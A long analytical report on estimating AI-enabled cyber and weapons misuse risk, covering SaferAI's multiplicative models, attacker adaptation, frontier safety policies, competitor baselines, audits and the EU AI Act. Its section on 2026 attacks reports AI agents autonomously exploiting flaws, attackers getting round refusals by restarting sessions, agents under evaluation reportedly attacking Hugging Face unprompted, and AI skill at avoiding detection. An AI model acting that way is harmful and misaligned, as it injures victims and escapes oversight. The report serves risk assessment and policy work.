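A team led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, did this for nine kinds of attack in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies the same four factors as the phishing example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

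The chance of success comes from a list of steps that the attacker must complete. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. For an invented ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment, the figures might be:

20% (get in) × 50% (spread to other computers) × 50% (encrypt the files) × 40% (stop the company restoring them) = 2%

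If AI raised the first figure to 30% and changed nothing else, the chance of success would rise to 3%. Improving steps that usually work matters much less. Even a perfect tool could improve a step that succeeds 85% of the time by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, so the team saved time by not asking experts about steps with success rates of 85% or higher.

SaferAI's baseline is a world where AI is no real help to attackers. Under NIST's draft guidance on misuse, by contrast, a developer compares its new model with the tools attackers already have. SaferAI's baseline is therefore more useful to a government that wants to know what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime than to a company deciding whether to release one more model.

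To estimate AI's effect, the team linked each factor to a benchmark. It told experts which hacking tasks a model could complete and asked what attackers with that model would achieve. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. A computer drew random values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

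The work was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

### Dividing up the increase

Suppose 100 gangs each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Now suppose AI attracts 50 more gangs, lets each gang make 14 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 3%.

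| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Attempts by each | 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 29% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 35% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 | 0% |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$1 million** | **$3.15 million** | **3.15** | |

No factor has risen by more than half, but the expected harm has more than tripled.

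The last column takes some care. If the analyst adds the new gangs first, they seem to be responsible for $500,000 of the increase, because harm rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. If the analyst adds them last, they seem to be responsible for $1.05 million, because harm is already at $2.1 million when they arrive. The SaferAI team avoids this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that the order makes no difference. When every factor rises or stays the same, the rule is:

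share of a factor = log(what AI multiplies it by) ÷ log(what AI multiplies the total by)

For the number of gangs, this is log 1.5 ÷ log 3.15, or about 35%. (The shares in the table add up to 99% because of rounding.) A factor that fell would get a negative share, and in that case the team divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms.

The shares are useful because the same total harm can call for different responses. If the harm had reached $3.15 million because 315 gangs were using the old methods, policing might help more than better software. If the success rate had tripled, companies would need stronger defences.

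### Seven rises and two falls

The team compared its baseline with the best AI of October 2025. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable governments).

| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, by the largest factor of the nine |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
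| 3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

No single factor was the main cause of the changes in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The team also estimated the harm with a future AI that could reliably complete every task in the benchmarks, and the estimated risk was significantly higher still.

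The two falls are suspicious. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but skilled attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them. The team also identifies a statistical cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow. Suppose the baseline allows a 90% chance that an attack costs $100,000 and a 10% chance that it costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $290,000. If a simulated expert then gives a range of $100,000 to $150,000 for attacks with AI, the expected harm falls by more than half, to about $125,000, even though the expert never suggested that a typical attack would do less damage.

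They also differed from the human experts on small-company ransomware, the only scenario that both groups estimated. Their probabilities were close to the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of it.

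The team rightly recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but thinks the results may still help to rank risks. That seems optimistic for comparisons between scenarios, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on one language model's guesses and the errors lowered the results for some scenarios more than others. The team's better argument is that published numbers let experts find out where they disagree. Two specialists who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects 100 gangs and the other 1,000.

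### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers respond to defences, a deeper problem that better data would not remove. Suppose a gang makes 20 ransomware attempts a year, 10 against Hospital A and 10 against Hospital B. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. Hospital A then improves its security, which cuts the chance of success there to 1%.

| | Attempts on A | Attempts on B | Expected harm at A | Expected harm at B | Total |
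|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| After, on paper | 10 | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| After, if the gang moves | 0 | 20 | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

The gang wants money and doesn't care which hospital pays, so it makes all 20 attempts on Hospital B, and the total risk stays the same. An analyst who changes only the success rate, and not where the gang attacks, will wrongly report that risk has fallen by 45%.

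The improvement may still help if Hospital B follows, because harm then falls to $200,000 wherever the gang goes. The multiplied figures show each hospital's improvement saving $900,000, but the first actually saves nothing and the second saves $1.8 million. The total is correct, but the figures would mislead anyone who can afford only one improvement.

Terrorism specialists had this argument in 2008. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Louis Anthony Cox objected that the three factors are not independent, because terrorists choose targets partly by how vulnerable they are and how much damage an attack would do. Multiplying separate estimates can therefore lead a government to spend money in the wrong places. The same year, the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism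 assessment, in which experts had assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices. The council wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing goals, and advised it not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the flaws.

Cox's point about independence also applies to the invented gangs. If the 50 newcomers attack only tiny businesses and do $10,000 of damage each time, expected harm with AI is $2.31 million, not $3.15 million. An expert who estimated the damage without knowing who the newcomers were would miss this.

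The SaferAI team acknowledges that attackers and defenders adapt. It cites Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them, and now increasingly just steals them. The models also allow for some flexibility within an attack. If a gang can try two independent ways in, each with a 20% chance of working, its chance of getting in is 20% + 20% − (20% × 20%) = 36%. If the defender closes one, the gang's chance falls to 20% rather than to zero.

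The models do not include new defences, partly because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though it says it could readily add them. Movement between scenarios would be harder to add, because a gang that switched from large companies to small ones would have to move from one model to another. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt, and plan to keep updating their basket of attacks. These updates would help somewhat by recording changes after they happened, but they would not predict them.

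An AI developer can make the same mistake as the analyst with the two hospitals. A strong fraud filter may greatly reduce fraud on the developer's model while the fraudsters move to an open-weight one. The objection is weaker when the attacker has fewer targets to choose from. A spy who wants the plans for a particular aircraft can't switch to an easier target such as a hospital, though he can still try another way into the aircraft company.

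### Modeling what the attacker wants

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks offered a reply in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). In their approach, the defender estimates what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and works out which attack would then look best to the attacker, rather than directly guessing how often each target will be attacked. The defender then chooses a defence accordingly. Because the defender is usually unsure about the attacker's goals, the method uses probabilities for those as well.

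Suppose the hospitals' insurer can pay to protect only one of them. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the gang cares only about money, and a 30% chance that it has a grudge against Hospital A and will attack nobody else. If the insurer protects A, a gang that wants money will make 20 attempts on B and do $2 million of damage, while a gang with a grudge will keep attacking A and do $200,000. Expected harm is then:

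0.7 × $2 million + 0.3 × $200,000 = $1.46 million

If the insurer protects B instead, either kind of gang will make all 20 attempts on A, and expected harm will stay at $2 million. The insurer should therefore protect A, even though the hospitals are equally vulnerable and an attack on either would do the same damage.

This answers the objection in principle. It also requires less information than traditional game theory, which often assumes that each side knows the other's goals. But the insurer had to estimate the 70%, and goals are harder to observe than attacks. The attacker may also try to predict the defender, who then has to predict the attacker's prediction, and the analyst must decide how many rounds of this to model. Shostack's doubts about profiling attackers apply here, because a wrong guess about motives leads to a wrong choice of defence.

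For cybercrime, guesses about what attackers want may be fairly good, since most ransomware gangs want money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, an analyst could keep the old estimates of what attackers want and revise only the estimates of what they can do.

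### Attacks with AI in 2026

The NCSC has since published evidence from real attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a November report on what the agency had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the findings. Attackers were using AI agents with tools originally meant for red teams, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex, which was also reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

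An attacker using AI may need to do very little. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports an analyst's account of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The analyst, who works at the security company CrowdStrike, said that the attacker chose the target and asked the AI to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The analyst also said that many groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that some start a new session when the model refuses. This supports the SaferAI team's assumption that attackers can get full use of a model's abilities.

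These reports match some earlier forecasts. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems that their owners had not updated. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise judged that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, not breakthrough abilities.

The reports match the nine models less closely. Speed and low cost should let each attacker make more attempts, but the number of attempts was not the most important factor in any of the models. The simulated experts had assumed that a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit attackers. Cheap AI models seem to have made infrastructure less of a constraint. The risk of arrest may still matter, because the NCSC describes the agents' activity as noisy and easy to detect. It warns that future tools may be stealthier, and the Gemini tests in 2025 suggested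 that avoiding detection was one of AI's better skills.

The November report does not measure uplift. A "marked rise" in attacks that use AI does not imply an equal rise in attacks overall, since some of the attackers would have struck anyway with older tools. Noisy attacks are also easier to notice and report. To estimate the first two factors, an analyst would need to know how many attackers were new and how many attempts the others had made before. The success rate is even harder to estimate, because victims seldom publicise failed attacks and can't report those they never detected.

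Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the beginning of November, officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the later warning, because attackers can do a great deal with old flaws before they need new ones.

There is clearer evidence that the best models have become more capable. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations on 1 December that AI progress had changed their risk. Two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The SaferAI team's "state of the art" is the AI of October 2025, which solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of the team's two benchmarks. Because the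 team tied its estimates to benchmark scores, an analyst can get estimates for a higher score without interviewing the experts again. But the estimates don't cover a model that can do more than the hardest task in the benchmarks.

Defenders have adapted too. The head of the NCSC said in November that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. The agency also plans a national network of defensive AI agents, and believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest in using it. These efforts could make the models' estimates too high. They can also cause harm. CyberScoop mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to have resulted partly from the rush to install fixes. A threat model of the attackers would not include those outages, but a reliability test of the updated systems might have caught some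 of them.

According to CSIS, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, with no malicious user involved. A count of human attackers would not have included these agents either.

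## Company safety policies: which attackers they name and what they compare with

AI companies have committed to act on severe risks in frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will test its models for these risks and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to publish one. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that helped pay for the wet-lab trial, says the policies cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, with clear thresholds at which a company may pause.

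To turn a threat model into a commitment, a company first picks a harm, such as a biological attack, and an attacker who would need help to cause it. It then works out what an AI model would have to do for that attacker, and makes this ability a capability threshold. Finally, it designs tests for the ability and states which safeguards it will add if a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for instance, concerns help for novices. A model might reach it partly by explaining basic laboratory techniques, which an expert already knows. If OpenAI had chosen an expert attacker, it would have needed a different threshold and different tests.

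### Which companies name an attacker

James Zhang read the policies that twelve developers had in place on 21 April 2026. He copied out each company's description of the people who might use its models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table paraphrases these descriptions.

| Company | Attackers named for weapons | Attackers named for cyberattacks |
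|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; moderately resourced teams with expert support; well-resourced groups | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory experience of biology; a "determined actor" | A "determined actor" |
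| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million in compute |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | None directly, only work that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
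| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | Actors working alone; professional hackers |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most precise description of an attacker. Its policy concerns a model that would give this undergraduate a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. "Substantial" is vague, but testers could recruit or imitate such a student, and they would know how much time and computing power to allow. "Well-resourced" is much less specific, because it could mean $50,000 or $50 million.

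Vague labels also make test results hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders can't tell how alarming this is without knowing which governments Anthropic had in mind, or what those governments could already do.

Several companies promise to test their models realistically. OpenAI, for example, aims to draw out about as much of a model's capability in testing as the most capable attackers it expects could. Zhang points out that nobody can check such a promise unless the company has said who the attackers are.

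Developers that release open-weight models have the most reason to describe attackers in advance, because they can't withdraw the models afterwards. Yet Zhang notes that two of them, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have hardly taken part in this kind of disclosure.

The survey also describes the twelve policies as they stood in April, and any of them may have changed since. Meta had replaced its policy 13 days before the survey and Anthropic 19 days before, while Magic's was almost two years old.

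### Zhang's six attributes and RAND's five tiers

Zhang proposes that companies describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. He describes two attackers this way. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, and has several months but little money. The other is a gang of five that wants to make money quickly from cyberattacks.

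| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | 1: uses existing apps | 5: makes breakthroughs | 2 | 3 |
| Prior knowledge of the field | 1: none | 5: intuitive mastery | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | 1: one person or a small cluster | 5: an institution of 100 or more | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 1: what anyone can get | 4: large permanent facilities | 2 | 3 |
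| Money | 1: under $1,000 | 5: over $10 million | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 1: under a day | 5: over six months | 4 | 2 |

The money tiers are based on records of what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, which puts them in the two lowest tiers. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A company that tested only for the typical plot would therefore leave out some of the most ambitious ones.

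Other tiers leave more room for disagreement, so two companies could easily rate the same attacker differently. In one of Zhang's own examples, the graduate has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer apps. That fits tier 1 for technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns tier 2, which is for people who run their own models.

RAND uses a single scale instead. In a 2024 study of how to protect model parameters from theft, which Zhang summarises, RAND researchers sorted attackers into five tiers:

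1. Amateurs
2. Professionals making an opportunistic attempt, such as one security specialist with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. Leading cyber-capable institutions carrying out standard operations
5. The most capable of these institutions carrying out their top-priority operations

A single scale is easier to use, and Google DeepMind refers to it when setting security levels. But it works best when skill, money and time increase together. Magic's undergraduate has a hundred times the budget of the tier 2 specialist but probably less skill, so he doesn't fit neatly into any tier.

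With either system, a tester can show why the same result supports different conclusions about different attackers. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $100 in computing. An amateur with $500 can afford five attempts. If the attempts are independent, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. RAND's specialist can spend $10,000 on a hundred attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A company could therefore truthfully report that the attack usually fails if it is worried about amateurs, or that it usually works if it is worried about specialists.

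The attacker also affects which tests are relevant. Suppose a model answers 90% of specialist questions correctly but plans long projects badly. The graduate gains little, because he knows his field and mainly needs help with planning and logistics. The gang could gain a lot, because it lacks that specialist knowledge. Zhang therefore recommends planning tasks with expert volunteers for the graduate, and tests of knowledge over several sessions for the gang. Adding up the tiers would hide this difference, because the totals are similar (13 for the graduate and 15 for the gang).

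### How outsiders graded the policies

Describing the attacker is only part of a threat model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as two closely connected tasks: tracing how a hazard could lead to harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that led the work on nine kinds of cyberattack.

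In December 2025, another SaferAI team graded the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave overall scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. On risk modeling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the rest between 4% and 29%. Meta had published specific scenarios, and xAI had listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company had published the likelihood and severity of its scenarios, so each had published no more than half of what Touzet and colleagues' definition requires.

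A company's policy can describe the steps of an attack without saying who the attacker is, or describe the attacker but little else. xAI ranked second for risk modeling, although Zhang later found no attacker in its policy. Magic's policy precisely describes an attacker, an undergraduate, but the company scored only 11% overall.

The thresholds were mostly vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for expressing them in numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its limit at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. MIRI had suggested that companies state what probability of such harm they would accept, but neither did. Ten companies also did little or nothing to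 track changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

The grades cover only published policies, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. SaferAI based the criteria on its own earlier proposal, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. It also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Graders disagree about the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding that no company published probabilities is more reliable than the ranking, because it depends much less on how SaferAI weighted its criteria.

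### Compared with what?

A company that has described its attacker still has to decide what to compare its model with. In this invented example, invoice fraud would cost $50 million a year if gangs had the company's new model. The other figures are what the fraud would cost if they had only the tools in the first column.

| Baseline | Yearly losses at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
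|---|---|---|
| No AI | $25 million | $25 million |
| The tools of 2023 | $30 million | $20 million |
| The company's previous model | $42 million | $8 million |
| A rival's current model | $49 million | $1 million |

All four figures are correct, and a company could choose whichever suited it. The control group in the wet-lab trial had no AI, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rivals' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of companies' safety policies, found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used.

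Comparison with rivals is the most disputed choice in these policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies allowed for it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's situation, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind might relax its protection against theft if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon's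 place on the list is debatable, because it compares its models with "existing tools" and its only example is internet search.

In its 2025 policy, Meta made the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker without access to one could use the other, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, though exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have become ill without exposure in that owner's mine, but some courts would hold all five liable.

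Anthropic and Meta have since replaced these policies, so their current rules may differ.

### The case for comparing with rivals, and the objections

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they allowed the comparison. They reasoned that strict safeguards on their own models do little to reduce the total risk if a fraudster can get the same help from a rival company's model. Safeguards also take time and money, although neither company gave this as a reason.

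The argument requires a company to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, which it may not be able to establish because rivals keep some of this secret. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them.

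Attackers also have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. If they can do more harm with both models than with either alone, a second loosely protected model adds risk even when it is no better than the first. For example, a gang might use one model to write its emails and the other to build its login pages.

The argument is weakest for harms that need no attacker. Suppose a company with 50 million users relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, and the share of users who get dangerous health advice rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The number affected rises from 50 to 500, and those people are no safer because the rival also has a poor record. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is roughly 2%.

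Small increases can also add up. In the earlier example, ten companies' models each let attackers do 5% more damage than the last, so every company could keep a promise to add no more than 5% at a time while the damage attackers could do kept growing.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
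| 10th | 5% | 63% |

No company breaks its promise, and one could even avoid the limit by splitting a large increase across several releases. A limit of 25% above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up the "boiling frog" problem. They also warn of a faster decline, in which one careless company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business.

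Marginal risk is still worth measuring because it is the part of the risk that a company's own decision can change. If the company in the invoice-fraud example compared its model only with a world without AI, it might withhold the model to prevent $25 million in losses, but $24 million of those losses would happen anyway. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because testers can give two models the same tasks, whereas nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to estimate their probability with confidence.

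Other industries also use this idea. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. But this principle is meant to prevent any increase in risk. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

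*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Companies could also report the added risk against both baselines. In the example, the company would report that its model adds $1 million to current losses, and that losses are now $25 million higher than they would be without AI. The first figure is more useful for deciding on a single release, while the second shows how far the risk has already risen. But no single company is responsible for the second figure, and a company that held back a release because of it would mostly lose customers to its rivals. Enforcing a limit on the total would probably require a government or an agreement among companies.

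### Who checks the company's choice of attacker?

Companies mostly choose the attacker, design the tests and judge the results themselves. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic mentioned having outsiders validate its threat models, and only those about the security of its AI models. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review checked whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. G42 promised annual external audits, which would also check compliance with its own policy.

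California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make them vague, since a company is unlikely to break a promise about attackers if its policy doesn't describe any.

Zhang proposes an independent body to audit companies. It would first check that a company's policy describes its attackers by all six attributes, and then, each time the company released a model, that the tests matched those descriptions. It would also publish the attacker profiles and test results in a register, showing which kinds of attackers nobody had tested for. If companies registered their profiles before testing, they could not quietly switch to a weaker attacker after a bad result. They could still choose a weak attacker from the start, because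 the auditors would check only that the description was complete and that the tests matched it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

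Under the timetable, the auditors have little to audit against at first. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 but to have minimum standards for their technical controls only by 31 January 2027. The standards are internal, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An auditor can't judge whether a control is robust without knowing whom it should stop. Two of the six signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX (through xAI, now part of it), named no attackers in the policies Zhang surveyed in April. Unless they have named some since, their auditors will have to choose an attacker themselves or test the controls without specifying one.

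Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might check controls it helped design, or agree to leave out the most serious risks, and customers could mistake its narrow report for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is fair. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Murdoch and colleagues found the same problem among laboratories that certify security products.

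One remedy would be to copy the protection profiles of the Common Criteria. A government body could write a shared list of attackers, which companies could add to but not shorten. An auditor could then compare Nvidia with OpenAI, and neither company could drop an attacker because its own safeguards were weak. Today's protection profiles cover only weak attackers, so the government body would have to resist pressure to list only attackers that every company could handle.

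## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: property duties and attacker scenarios in one law

The European Union (EU) started from properties but has gone some way towards a shared list of attackers. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a trial list of questions for organisations to use in assessing their own systems. Most concern matters such as human oversight, privacy and bias, but a few concern attackers. The group wanted organisations to consider how somebody might attack a system and whether it could have a dual use, and suggested not releasing it as one possible precaution. In the final list, from 2020, the group also asked whether organisations had assessed the risk of malicious use. A university could truthfully answer yes to all of these questions without saying who the malicious users were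 or what they could do without its assistant.

The AI Act, a binding law the EU adopted in 2024, applies the two methods to different kinds of AI. Companies that make AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, must give those systems certain properties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must work out how somebody, or the model itself, could use the model's abilities to cause large-scale harm.

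### Duties for high-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 9 of the Act sets out how the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage risks. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use, then estimate the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

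Foreseeable misuse need not be malicious. A manager who uses a hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss is misusing it in this sense. In *Risk Management System*, the appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, interprets the duty as covering malicious actors too. That seems right, since fraud is as foreseeable as carelessness, but the provider doesn't have to describe the attackers or compare the system with the tools those attackers already have.

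Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best defences against phishing are outside the model, much of the phishing risk may fall outside the article. One paragraph of the article calls for measures against the risks of intended use without mentioning misuse, though a later paragraph is broader. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, makes clear that providers should also reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse.

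The Act is stricter about thresholds than NIST's framework, although it lets providers choose the numbers. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

Article 15 covers the properties of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and protect it from attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool it. As in STRIDE, these are attacks on the system, not misuse of it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of each property without giving figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and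 in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

### The property duties are postponed

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to cover the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before the duties began. The concern is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" without an agreed way to measure it.

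Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same law extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which made some testing for unfairness easier. The law also added two prohibitions, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS says took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate sexual images of children, and the other covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The second prohibition depends on consent, which a model can't determine from a photo.

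The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The part of the law that deals most directly with attackers is therefore in force, but the main property duties are not yet.

### How a developer identifies systemic risks

*Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than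 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 is short, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. Most of the method is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting.

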